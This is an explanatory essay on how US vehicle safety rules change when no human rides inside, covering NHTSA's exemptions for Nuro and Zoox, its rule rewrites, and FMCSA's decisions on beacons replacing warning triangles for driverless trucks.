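# How safety obligations change when no human is inside an autonomous vehicle or system

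## What did the human on board do for safety?

Road safety law developed around vehicles with people in them. The driver steered, looked out for others, dealt with breakdowns and was held responsible when something went wrong. Many vehicle design rules existed to protect or help the driver. Now that delivery robots and driverless trucks travel with nobody inside, regulators have had to work out what happens to each duty, and the answers differ considerably from one duty to the next.

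When a tractor-trailer breaks down and stops on the shoulder of an interstate highway, the driver has ten minutes to set out warning devices. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking in the United States, requires three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (roadside flares), placed at specified spots behind and in front of the truck. A truck with an empty cab has no one to place them. Two developers of automated trucks, Waymo and Aurora, told the agency that compliance was "not feasible" for autonomous commercial vehicles "without a human on board." FMCSA denied them an exemption in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). In October 2026 it allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead, as Garner-Bunch reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026).

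Such breakdowns are still rare because the fleets are small. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026), an April notice on Aurora's later application, puts the company's fleet at 109 heavy trucks. Aurora expected to have more than 200 trucks equipped to drive themselves by the end of the year and possibly thousands within five years, though trucks in that count may still have a person on board.

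The triangle rule is minor, and it is useful here mainly because it makes the missing person easy to notice. In other cases, the person on board did work that nobody had written down. That work divides into roughly seven jobs, though they overlap somewhat and no statute divides them this way.

1. Being protected by the rules. Much of vehicle design law exists to keep the people inside from harm: a seat belt holds a driver in place when the car hits a wall.
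2. Driving. Someone watches the road and works the controls, and on seeing a ball roll out between parked cars, brakes for the child who may follow it.
3. Taking over when automation fails. When lane-keeping gives up in heavy rain, the driver steers.
4. Working at the roadside. After a breakdown the driver sets out the triangles, looks at the load and tells the firefighters what is in the trailer.
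5. Witnessing events. A driver who feels a bump in a parking lot gets out, finds the dented door and leaves a note.
6. Being punishable. An officer who stops a speeding car has somebody to hand the ticket to.
7. Sharing the risk. People slow down on an icy bridge partly because they would go over the side with the car.

Some of what the human on board did for safety does not need to be replaced. *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020), issued by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for vehicles, covers the R2X, a delivery vehicle with no seats and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It excused the maker from fitting mirrors and a windshield of approved glass, because the vehicle has no occupants to use the mirrors or be protected by the glass. Drug tests and limits on working hours for truck drivers also seem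 unnecessary when software drives, because software does not get intoxicated or tired. FreightWaves' *DOT moves to clear the road for self-driving trucks* describes a bill in Congress that would exempt fully automated trucks from both.

Vehicle data can now take the place of a human witness to a crash, and in some ways it is better. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named companies to report crashes that cause injury or certain property damage if the automation was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Cameras and sensors usually allow a prompt and detailed report, probably more reliable than a shaken driver's memory. A person at the scene would look for injuries, but NHTSA warns that a company may learn from its data that an air bag went off and still not know whether anyone was hurt.

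Punishment and shared risk are harder to transfer. A company can pay a fine, and a bad crash may cost it far more, but nobody in its offices will be hurt in the crash. It is hard to say how much ordinary caution comes from fear of injury, and a machine without fear may well drive more carefully than a person with it. The legal difficulty is that no rule ever required drivers to be afraid. When an agency amends the triangle rule, or grants an exemption from it (a temporary permission to depart from a safety rule on stated terms), it has to say what will take the driver's place. Nothing requires anyone to do this for an unwritten safeguard, so the safeguard disappears with the driver unless someone notices and writes a substitute.

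### Driverless, occupantless and unattended

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers. Both federal agencies use it in their decisions. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, even if only on certain roads and in certain conditions. SAE sorts automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation, with no limit on where the system can drive). Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADSs.

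The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is important for safety law because the job of taking over passes from the person to the machine. A Level 3 system drives, but a person must stay ready to take over when it fails or reaches the edge of its permitted conditions. If that person does nothing, the vehicle may be able to do no more than stop in its own lane. A Level 4 system must bring itself to a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. In SAE's example, it does so even after a complete power failure. This requirement applies only within a defined set of roads and conditions.

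The levels describe the role that a design gives a person, regardless of what the person actually does. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. The levels also don't specify who is inside the vehicle. SAE International's one-page chart for the public, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), gives a local driverless taxi as its example of Level 4, and notes that pedals and a steering wheel "may or may not be installed".

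We therefore need separate terms for who is present. A vehicle is driverless when no human inside is driving it or ready to drive it. It may still carry passengers or an observer, meaning a person who rides in a driverless truck with no duty to drive it. An occupantless vehicle is designed never to carry a person. An unattended system operates with no one present and no one watching it continuously. For example, a robotaxi with a family in the back is driverless but not occupantless. An occupantless cargo pod is not unattended if an employee watches it on a screen for the whole trip.

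Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems* (2021) describes two roles a remote employee may have. In remote assistance, the employee advises or authorises the system, which keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the employee steers, brakes or accelerates, and SAE does not count this as automated driving. It is disputed whether either role can make up for having no one on board.

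Software can also run unattended. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using software tools and acting on outside systems. Its user may start it in the evening and read the results the next morning. The table compares it with five kinds of vehicle in typical use.

| Case | Who is inside | Who is nearby | Who is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with a passenger | A passenger with no driving duty | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | The passenger, if awake; remote staff when the vehicle asks for help |
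| Truck with an observer | The observer | Traffic at highway speed | The observer; company staff at a distance |
| Truck with an empty cab | Nobody on this trip | Traffic at highway speed; police or tow crews after a stop | Company staff at a distance, not always continuously |
| Cargo pod without seats | Nobody, ever | Street traffic; the customer who unloads it | Remote staff, who may be able to drive it |
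| Sidewalk robot | Nobody, ever | Pedestrians within arm's reach | Remote staff, not always continuously |
| AI agent | Nobody; there is no inside | Nobody physically, but people whose accounts, files or websites it touches | Sometimes its user; often only a log |

The same truck may run with an observer in the cab one day and with nobody on board the next. On both days the ADS drives and must reach a safe stop unaided. Removing the observer therefore doesn't change who drives, but it removes someone who can notice smoke, help with physical tasks, talk to a police officer and describe a crash, and who has as much stake in arriving safely as a driver would. A robotaxi passenger is somewhere in between, exposed to the danger and able to describe it afterwards, but with no duty to do anything at the roadside.

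A seat belt will never have a purpose in the cargo pod, but it still has one in the empty truck, because a truck that runs empty today may have a person in its seat tomorrow.

Federal permissions do not always depend on whether a human is on board. Aurora noted in its 2026 application that the beacon exemption would cover its Level 4 trucks even with a human driver present. That driver could get out and place warning triangles, but the exemption was based on the level of automation.

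### Who regulates what

American law divides the regulation of autonomous vehicles among several authorities. NHTSA sets and enforces vehicle performance standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. FMCSA regulates the trucking business, including maintenance, drivers' working hours and conduct at the roadside. States license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. Cities regulate their sidewalks where state law allows, so they matter for delivery robots but hardly at all for interstate trucks. None of these bodies is responsible for AI agents.

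NHTSA does not test vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its standards, which cover things like brakes and lamps, and the agency steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. In the R2X decision, NHTSA said it had no standard for how well an ADS drives, so a manufacturer could fit an ADS unless it posed an unreasonable risk to safety. There was still no such standard in the autumn of 2026. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reported that NHTSA was preparing an advance notice on minimum standards of ADS competence, which is a request for views made before a rule is even proposed.

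FMCSA's rules, by contrast, mention the driver constantly, but according to FreightWaves, the agency interprets them as not requiring a human driver. In principle, a truck can therefore operate with no one on board, but it cannot set out a warning triangle, so companies apply for exemptions. FMCSA may grant one only if it finds that safety would probably be at least as good as under the ordinary rule. The agency was already working on a general rule for ADS trucks when it denied Waymo and Aurora an exemption in December 2024, and according to Fischer, it was still developing that rule in September 2026. In the meantime, much depends on individual applications.

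States exercise their power most clearly through permits. In August 2026, California gave Aurora and another developer, Kodiak, its first permits to test automated trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the underlying rules repealed (Popa, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, 2026). A truck that satisfies both federal agencies can therefore still be barred from driving in a state.

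This arrangement assumed that the driver and the vehicle were separate. Federal officials assessed the vehicle, while the states tested drivers before licensing them and could take the licence away afterwards. An ADS is a driver built into the vehicle, so it falls within both federal and state responsibilities. The US Department of Transportation (DOT), the parent of both agencies, acknowledged some of this in the automated vehicle strategy it published in September 2026. Fischer notes DOT's example that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. Running a red light, once a matter for the driver and a local court, could now contribute to a nationwide recall.

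The strategy does not change the division between federal and state authority, though the department may want to. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, quoted a letter from Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy that same summer asking for a voluntary pilot programme that could override state law, "to avoid a patchwork of State laws".

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts central government in charge of authorising vehicles and licensing the companies that run them without a driver. In Germany, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and state authorities approve the area where it may operate. The European Union sets the technical requirements for vehicle types across its market and leaves traffic law to member countries.

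## Which vehicle safety rules fall away when nobody rides inside?

Nuro, a Californian maker of delivery vehicles, asked NHTSA in October 2018 to exempt its R2X from three requirements. NHTSA agreed nearly sixteen months later, and the R2X became the first vehicle with an ADS to receive an exemption under the agency's general powers. All three requirements existed for the benefit of a person inside, so NHTSA examined what purpose each one still served with nobody inside and whether it affected people outside.

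Regulators had few requirements to waive for Nuro's R2X because it is legally a low-speed vehicle. This class was created in 1998, when people had begun driving golf-cart-sized electric cars on public roads. It covers four-wheeled vehicles with a top speed between 20 and 25 miles per hour and a loaded weight below 3,000 pounds. Cars must meet a long series of federal standards, but low-speed vehicles must meet only one, which covers lamps, reflectors, a parking brake, mirrors, a windshield, seat belts, a rear camera and little else. The standard doesn't require a steering wheel or pedals, so Nuro could leave them out without asking for permission.

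Nuro also did not need permission to leave out seat belts. The standard requires a belt at each seat, and the R2X has no seats. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing officials, thought Nuro should have to apply for an exemption anyway, since manufacturers might otherwise decide for themselves which rules applied to them. The agency replied that the wording of the standard made an exemption unnecessary. The distinction matters because the public can comment before an exemption is granted and the agency can attach conditions to it, neither of which happens when a rule never applied.

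Nuro had already built an occupantless vehicle, the R1, that it certified as meeting the whole standard. The R1 had mirrors, approved glass and a compliant rear camera, and it began delivering groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, in December 2018. Nuro could therefore already send out a vehicle with nobody inside, and the exemption gave it more freedom over the vehicle's design.

### Mirrors, glass and a camera

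Mirrors let a driver see behind the vehicle and help occupants notice cyclists before opening a door. The R2X doesn't need them for either purpose, because its software uses cameras and other sensors and nobody rides inside. Mirrors would still stick out from its sides, where they could hit pedestrians or cyclists. NHTSA thought the added danger was small but real, and pointed out that its standard for mirrors on other vehicles already forbids sharp edges that could injure pedestrians.

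Approved windshield glass gives the driver a clear view and helps keep occupants inside the vehicle in a crash. Neither purpose applied to Nuro's vehicle, which had no driver or occupants. Nuro also argued that leaving out the glass would make the vehicle safer for pedestrians. Approved glass is heavy and rigid, so the pillars at the front corners have to be strong enough to hold it, which makes the corners hard. Without the glass, Nuro could fit a panel and corners that give way on impact. The panel would still look like a windshield so that people could tell which end was the front.

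The third requirement, on "linger time", is that the rear camera's picture must disappear from the display when a driver finishes reversing, because it might distract someone driving forwards. Software can process all its cameras at once, so it can't be distracted in this way. Nuro argued that switching off the rear view would partly blind the system whenever the vehicle moved forwards. The vehicle would then have less information about, say, a cyclist coming up from behind, which could endanger people outside, though less directly than the mirrors could. The agency saw no reason why more information would make the driving worse.

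Even the camera test was written for a vehicle with a driver. It required a full fuel tank, an adjusted driver's seat, a positioned steering wheel and a driver's door to open. Nuro proposed replacing these with a full battery, a remote operator's seat, wheels pointing straight ahead and the cargo doors. The agency accepted the substitutes, although the state administrators were sceptical about the remote operator's seat.

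### What the comparison left out

An exemption must be in the public interest and also satisfy one of four further grounds. NHTSA used two of them for the R2X. One is for low-emission vehicles and allows some loss of safety if it is not unreasonable. The other requires overall safety at least equal to that of a vehicle without an exemption. The R2X qualified under both because the agency found no loss of safety.

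The finding depends heavily on the vehicle used for comparison. NHTSA compared the exempt R2X with a hypothetical compliant R2X, which had mirrors, approved glass and a camera image that switched off on time. Both versions had nobody inside and used the same ADS, so the comparison would have come out the same however well or badly the ADS drove, even if it ran one in ten red lights.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that the standards contain "an implicit human operator bias". A mirror prevents a crash only if someone looks in it and reacts, so on this view Nuro should have had to show that its system would respond as a person using mirrors would. Advocates for Highway Safety made a similar point about the rear camera, which saves a child behind the car only if the driver brakes. The agency answered that the camera standard covers the information given to the driver,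 not braking. More generally, under the statute the agency had to judge relative safety and had no legal minimum of absolute safety to apply.

This seems like the right reading of the statute. Refusing the exemption would mostly have put mirrors back on a vehicle with the same software. But the critics had noticed a real gap. The mirror rule was written for a driver whom a state had tested and licensed. NHTSA dropped the mirror because an automated system now monitors the vehicle's surroundings, but it didn't examine how well the system does this. To guard against poor performance, it relied on its power to act against defects, the small number of vehicles and the conditions it attached to the exemption. It also left open whether driving quality might be relevant for a vehicle that needed exemption from many more standards.

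Nuro had described the vehicle's softer front end as a "crumple zone" for pedestrians, meaning a part that absorbs energy by collapsing. Advocates for Highway Safety and the state administrators complained that Nuro had given too little information to judge whether it worked. The agency agreed that documentation was missing and gave the feature no weight. It found only that removing the windshield would do no harm. Whether the new front would help a pedestrian remained unproven, and none of the conditions required Nuro to find out.

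The Center for Auto Safety also asked for a release inside the cargo compartments, like the handle that lets a trapped person out of a car trunk. The agency encouraged Nuro to consider one but said it had no legal basis to require it, because the trunk standard doesn't apply to low-speed vehicles. The lack of seats is a weak reason to omit the release, since a child can climb into a compartment designed for groceries.

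### The conditions Nuro accepted

The statute lets NHTSA attach whatever terms it considers appropriate, including terms that have nothing to do with the safety comparison. The agency used this freedom to keep watch on the driving that it had not assessed. The main terms in NHTSA's decision were these:

- Nuro had to notify the agency within 24 hours of a crash and send detailed data within 7 days of that notice. The data included a timeline of the 30 seconds before the crash, with what the sensors detected and what the vehicle did.
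- Every 90 days it had to report miles travelled, traffic violations, sudden manoeuvres, attempts by police to interact with a vehicle, and every occasion on which a vehicle pulled itself over or a remote operator took control.
- It had to be able to send a stop order that would bring the whole fleet safely out of service as quickly as possible.
- After any cybersecurity incident that might affect safety, every R2X had to stop operating, and none could start again without the agency's approval.
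- Nuro had to keep ownership and control of the vehicles for as long as they existed.
- It had to run a hotline, or something similar, for safety concerns from the public and its own employees.
- It could build no more than 2,500 exempt vehicles in any twelve months, which is the statutory maximum.

Nuro and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, wanted much narrower reporting. The Alliance also wanted any reporting to end with the two-year exemption. The agency required reporting for the vehicles' useful life because it agreed with commenters that the vehicles might run longer than two years and change with each software update.

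Some of these terms replace things that the person on board used to do. The crash data serve as a witness's account, and the hotline gives bystanders someone to complain to. The stop order has no real equivalent for human drivers, because nobody could take every driver who had the same bad training off the road at once. It makes sense for a fleet in which every vehicle runs the same software and may share the same fault. But none of the terms sets a minimum standard of driving. They mainly help the agency find and stop bad driving, often after someone has encountered it.

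NHTSA's exemption for Nuro's R2 expired on February 10, 2022. Nuro later moved away from running its own delivery vehicles and in 2024 turned to licensing its driving software to other companies. The R2 case therefore tells us more about how NHTSA reasons than about how well the exemption's conditions work at scale.

### A general rule for vehicles without people

Seven weeks after Nuro's exemption ended, NHTSA wrote part of the reasoning behind it into its permanent rules. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) amended the crashworthiness standards, which cover how a vehicle protects the people inside it in a crash. These standards used terms like "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", which made little sense for a vehicle that had neither.

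For vehicles that carry passengers, the rule changes the wording of the standards but keeps the protection. A passenger in the front left seat, where the driver would have been, gets the protection that the standards already gave the front right passenger. NHTSA estimated that manufacturers would save about $995 per vehicle, mainly by leaving out steering controls, after accounting for the extra equipment the left seat would need.

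Removing the driver can also create a hazard inside the vehicle. If a vehicle can drive itself but keeps its steering wheel, a child might sit behind the wheel, where the air bag and steering column are suited to an adult. The agency had proposed that the vehicle should not move with a child in that seat. It dropped the idea for the time being, saying it wanted to know more about the risk and about less drastic solutions. Earlier cars needed no such rule because they could not go anywhere without a driver in that seat.

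For vehicles designed exclusively to carry property, the rule removes some crashworthiness requirements because there would be nobody inside to protect. These include the standards on how firmly a windshield stays in place and how far objects may push through it in a crash. The agency concluded that these requirements met no safety need in such vehicles, which is hard to dispute as far as the inside of the vehicle is concerned.

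Whether occupant standards apply depends on the vehicle's design. NHTSA first proposed to describe occupantless vehicles as those without a designated seating position, but the final text instead asks whether the vehicle is designed to carry at least one person. A driverless truck with a cab and seats therefore stays under any occupant standards for trucks of its type and weight, even when the cab is empty. A truck with no cab may fall outside them. The practical difference is probably smaller for heavy trucks than for vans, because many of the crash tests apply only to lighter vehicles.

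Exempting vehicles that carry no people makes sense for seat belt rules, but it also lets a manufacturer avoid a group of safety obligations by removing the cab, even though the truck's weight and speed stay about the same.

### Zoox and passengers without a driver

Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. It carries passengers, so most of the reasoning about empty vehicles doesn't apply. Zoox at first certified the vehicle as meeting all federal standards. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox maintained that it had done so in good faith, while acknowledging the agency's view that the standards required hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors. NHTSA then allowed a demonstration programme that covered only listed vehicles, and barred Zoox from selling them or charging for rides.

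On July 31, 2026, NHTSA (2026) granted Zoox a two-year exemption from parts of eight standards. Six are the same as or similar to those in Nuro's case: windshield wiping, windshield defrosting, glazing, rear visibility, lamps and brakes. The other two, on interior impacts and occupant crash protection, protect people inside the vehicle, and Zoox's vehicle will carry passengers. NHTSA granted the exemption on the ground that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The agency had explained in the Nuro decision that this ground allows it to look beyond each individual standard to the vehicle's broader safety.

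The cap is 2,500 vehicles a year, the same as Nuro's. NHTSA has added a new condition it calls enhanced oversight, under which it issues "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures. The law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* explains that a manufacturer can start building and deploying vehicles at once under an initial authorisation, and later ask the agency to modify it.

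Under Nuro's terms, when the company changed its software or the area where its vehicles could drive themselves, it described the change in its next 90-day report, although state or local law might require it to coordinate beforehand. Under the new scheme, a manufacturer must first ask NHTSA for a wider authorisation. The maturity of the driving system therefore becomes part of the decision about where and how the vehicles may operate, which it never was in the R2X comparison. The scheme doesn't set a general standard of competence, and NHTSA has to judge each request, but it can postpone an expansion without withdrawing the whole exemption.

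The agency had reason to want one. TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reports that Zoox had recently recalled its software over the way its vehicles handled heavy smoke. It also reports that Zoox needed a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet did not, because Zoox's vehicles lack steering wheels and pedals. In practice, this part of federal scrutiny begins when a company removes the driver's controls. A robotaxi with a steering wheel that nobody touches can go into service without an exemption, and so without the conditions attached to one.

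### The rules NHTSA proposed to rewrite in 2026

Exemptions are slow and temporary, and NHTSA would like manufacturers to need fewer of them. In March 2026 it proposed to drop the requirements for windshield wiping and defrosting systems in vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS) and no manual controls. That month, NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026) proposed the same for the display that shows which gear the vehicle is in. In June, according to Just Auto, the agency also proposed to drop the requirement for hand and foot brake controls in vehicles that only an ADS can drive, while keeping the rules on stopping distance.

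The brake proposal separates the requirement for a pedal from the requirement for stopping distance, which the old standard combined. The pedal is there for the driver, while the stopping distance also protects anyone in front of the vehicle and is just as important when the vehicle is empty.

NHTSA's October 2026 proposal would apply the same approach to lighting. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026), certain requirements for controlling turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams would apply only to vehicles with manual driving controls. The proposal would also let manufacturers fit blue-green marker lamps to show that an automated system is driving. The public comment period closed on November 25.

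The lamps would be optional. Potter reports in *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* that a vehicle using them would have four to eight, spread over the front, rear and both sides, at least 15 inches above the ground. They would shine steadily and switch on and off together. Garner-Bunch (2026) reports in *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* that trucks could use them too.

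Such a lamp would light up when the system is driving and nobody inside is expected to watch the road. The vehicle could be an empty truck, a robotaxi full of passengers, or a Level 3 car with a person behind the wheel. Mercedes-Benz tested turquoise lamps on a Level 3 system in California and Nevada. People outside can therefore tell from the lamp that they can't count on eye contact with a driver, but not whether there is anyone inside who could get out and help.

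The lamps are the only new feature in these proposals meant for people outside the vehicle, and manufacturers may leave them off. According to EconoTimes, NHTSA has not estimated how much they would improve safety and says it lacks the information to require them.

Rewriting the standards also removes an opportunity for NHTSA to set conditions. Nuro's conditions, which covered crash data, a stop order and a cap, existed because it needed an exemption. Once a standard no longer requires a brake pedal, a manufacturer can omit the pedal without applying for an exemption. The Standing General Order would still bring in crash reports from the companies it names, but the other conditions would have to come from a new general rule.

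### Whether anyone regulates the danger outside

The argument for dropping these rules is that they protect occupants, and the vehicle has none. Dropping them does not reduce safety if they protected only occupants and other rules protect everyone else. American law only partly meets the second condition.

Some federal rules protect people outside the vehicle, mostly by helping to prevent crashes. Required lamps make a vehicle visible, and brake standards limit its stopping distance. Electric low-speed vehicles built since September 2020 must make a minimum amount of noise so that pedestrians can hear them. State traffic law also applies, and the R2X's terms required it to obey that law at all times. NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle has a dangerous defect.

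The rules offer much less protection once the vehicle hits someone. NHTSA acknowledged that the low-speed standard does not require vehicles to limit injuries to pedestrians, and the Alliance noted that the standard doesn't regulate front-end stiffness either. By contrast, the European Union adopted tests in 2003 in which dummy heads and legs strike the front of new car models, and NHTSA proposed a head-impact test for American passenger vehicles in 2024. That proposal would not cover heavy trucks.

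People in other cars are also at risk, because a heavy vehicle with a high, stiff front can badly injure the occupants of a smaller car. Engineers call the match between two such vehicles crash compatibility. NHTSA left it out of the 2022 rule because the existing standards do not test for it. The agency said it was researching the subject and had no evidence of a compatibility problem with occupantless vehicles, but very few of these vehicles existed at the time to provide any.

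Dropping the crashworthiness standards for vehicles without passengers could put people in other cars at greater risk. A manufacturer that has to protect its own passengers will usually build a front end that absorbs energy, which may also help protect people in the other car. Without passengers or the standards that protect them, the manufacturer has less reason to do this. It could build a softer vehicle, as Nuro said it would, or a cheaper and more rigid one.

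For the R2X, limits on speed and weight made up for much of this, and NHTSA fairly called it a low-risk platform for that reason. A tractor-trailer loaded to 80,000 pounds and travelling at 65 miles per hour has about 180 times the kinetic energy of a fully loaded R2X at top speed. The R2X comparison could not settle how much danger other people should have to accept from a cabless truck. NHTSA could correctly find that the truck had no occupants to protect, but that finding would not address the risk to other road users.

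## Who does a truck driver's roadside duties when there is no driver?

A truck stopped on the shoulder mainly endangers people approaching from behind. The warning-triangle rule therefore still has a purpose when the cab is empty, unlike the rules on mirrors and windshields, which largely lose theirs. FMCSA and the truck developers took more than three and a half years to settle on a substitute for the driver who used to place the triangles.

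The rule applies whenever a commercial truck stops on the road or the shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic. The driver switches on the hazard flashers and then has at most ten minutes to set out the three triangles. On a divided highway, all three go behind the truck, one within 10 feet, one at 100 feet and one at 200 feet. On a two-way road, the third goes 100 feet ahead of the truck instead, for traffic coming the other way.

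If the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver has to put a triangle between 100 and 500 feet away in that direction to give people enough warning. The driver judges where an approaching car would first come into view and walks there. A lamp fixed to the cab can't be moved to that spot, and much of the later dispute was about how much that mattered.

### The application and its evidence

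In March 2023, FMCSA (2023) published an application from Waymo and Aurora to use amber flashing beacons, mounted high on the cab, in place of triangles. The companies requested a five-year exemption that would also cover "similarly situated companies." To qualify, they had to show that passing motorists would probably be at least as safe with beacons as with triangles.

The 51 public comments were evenly split, except for one that was neutral. The National Fraternal Order of Police supported the application, while the tow operators' association had concerns. Several supporters stressed how dangerous it is for a driver to walk along a highway carrying triangles, especially at night or in bad weather. That is a good argument for putting beacons on trucks with drivers, but FMCSA pointed out that the application concerned trucks that had no driver to protect, or carried one only for testing.

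The companies submitted two studies from 2022. For one, Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to have 48 people drive past a stopped truck on a closed track, half by day and half by night. The truck stood on the shoulder, in the lane ahead, or on the shoulder just after a curve. The researchers recorded whether each driver noticed the truck, recognised that it was stopped and reacted properly. They concluded that participants preferred beacons as a sign of a stopped truck, but when participants were asked which device signalled this better, eight in ten of those who answered chose triangles.

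For its study, Aurora parked a truck on the right shoulder of Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles behaved. The drivers didn't know about the study. Aurora put out beacons for eight minutes, then triangles for eight minutes. It did this at four places (a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and just beyond a hilltop), by day and by night, for a total of about 64 minutes per device. Motorists reacted to the two devices at similar rates and distances, and similar shares moved over. The response rate for beacons was 2.75 percent higher overall, but triangles did slightly better in five of the eight conditions.

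Neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. The lighting suppliers' institute asked for that comparison. Motorists may move over because they see a large truck with its hazard lights flashing. If so, beacons and triangles would score about the same even if neither helped, and we could not tell that from these studies.

### Why FMCSA refused in 2024

FMCSA denied the application in December 2024, partly because its terms were so loose. The companies proposed "at least one" light facing each way, somewhere high on the cab, or "any configuration of similar effectiveness". The agency thought other operators might fit whatever lamps they liked and assume the exemption covered them. It also could not tell how many trucks or companies would use the exemption.

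A more basic problem was the position of the beacons. Triangles stand behind the truck, but the beacons are on the cab, at the far end of the trailer from the traffic coming up behind. With a 53-foot trailer on a divided highway, the beacons are roughly 260 feet further from an approaching driver than the furthest triangle, which is nearly three seconds of driving at 65 miles per hour. On a straight road, a bright beacon is probably visible from far enough away to make up the difference easily. Around a bend it may not be, and a driver may see the back of the trailer first.

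The track test gave some support to this worry. At the curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with 12 of 12 with triangles. FMCSA said the beacons performed significantly worse there, which is too strong for numbers this small, because a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in five even if the two devices were equally good. But the companies had to show that beacons were likely to be as good as triangles, and a test with twelve drivers per device can't show that either.

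FMCSA also doubted that the curves in the studies were sharp. One of Aurora's curves appeared to be on a stretch with a 75 mph speed limit. Neither report described the weather, and neither covered a truck lying on its side or a trailer taller than the cab. People had apparently switched on the flashers and beacons in both studies, so neither study showed whether an automated truck would do this by itself, or how soon.

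Waymo and Aurora had answered some of these points in a two-and-a-half-page letter, without new data. They noted that their studies did include curves and a hilltop. They said a truck could draw on two separate power supplies, so that one electrical fault would not put out the beacons, and that triangles can fail too. Their best point was that beacons can come on at once, whereas a driver has up to ten minutes to place triangles. Until the triangles are out, oncoming drivers have only the hazard flashers to warn them.

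The refusal seems right on this evidence, though the request was very broad. The agency said it might accept an application with better-defined beacons, limited to named companies and particular places.

### From a lawsuit to a five-year exemption

CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks* reports that Aurora sued the Department of Transportation and FMCSA in January 2025. The company began running trucks with nobody behind the wheel that April without waiting for the result, according to Truck Drivers US.

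Aurora's workaround was to send a staffed truck near enough for someone to set out triangles around the stopped one. At 65 miles per hour a truck covers about 11 miles in ten minutes, so the helper had to stay close. This can work for a few trucks on one route, but a company with thousands would have to pay many drivers mainly to wait for breakdowns.

In October 2025 FMCSA gave Aurora a waiver, and the company said it would move to dismiss its lawsuit, according to CCJ's *FMCSA grants warning-device waiver to autonomous trucking company*. FMCSA can grant a waiver for up to three months without first asking for public comment. FMCSA (2026) reissued this one in January, April and July, so companies had been using beacons for six months before the public had another chance to object.

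FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) set much more specific terms than the 2023 application. Each truck needed a rear-facing lamp on either side of the cab and another facing forward, all at least 100 inches above the ground. The lamps had to flash at a different rate from the hazard lights and have redundant power. With the lamps and their mountings, the truck could be up to 122 inches wide, 20 inches wider than a standard trailer, so that people behind could see the lamps. Trucks had to keep mainly to interstate highways, where sharp bends are rare.

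The waiver was nearly as broad as what FMCSA had objected to ten months earlier. Any company with Level 4 trucks could join by certifying that it had the beacons and would follow the terms, and could start after one business day even if the agency hadn't replied. Kodiak joined. In return, companies had to report within five days any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on. They also had to send FMCSA a report on how often the beacons came on, for how long and why. They could ask the agency to keep the data confidential.

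Aurora cited its own figures when it applied for a five-year exemption in April 2026. According to FMCSA's summary of the application, 34 trucks had covered more than 500,000 miles in the first three months, with their beacons on for nearly 10 hours in total. Aurora knew of no faults and reported no collisions involving a truck stopped with its beacons on. No company had reported a crash to the agency under the waivers. This is useful evidence that the beacons work, but collisions with parked trucks are too rare for 10 hours without one to establish how the beacons affect the risk. Aurora resubmitted the two studies from 2022 as evidence of how motorists react.

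The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses, opposed the first application and campaigned against this one. Its members have an interest in keeping drivers in trucks, but it also objects on safety grounds. According to Truck Drivers US, it had argued that beacons might be hard to see when a truck stops within 500 feet of a curve, and that triangles keep working when the truck's electronics fail. In its 2026 comments, quoted by its own magazine Land Line, OOIDA said the research "does not prove that beacons are an adequate replacement". FMCSA had received nearly 300 comments by early May.

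Aurora replied that warning triangles can blow away or fall over. A member of the public quoted by CDLLife dismissed blind corners as an unlikely worry, since Aurora's trucks have redundant sensors and staff who monitor them remotely. But while remote staff may know within seconds that a truck has stopped just past a bend, they have no way to warn a driver about to come round it.

FMCSA granted the exemption in October 2026. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, gives the main terms:

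- It runs from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031, and covers Aurora and any other company with equivalent trucks that notifies FMCSA and shows that it meets the conditions.
- The beacons must come on as soon as possible and within five minutes at the latest, and stay on with the hazard lights for the whole stop. The first two waivers had allowed ten minutes.
- Each truck may use the exemption only on roads and in conditions for which its ADS has been validated.
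- The trucks may not carry passengers or hazardous materials.
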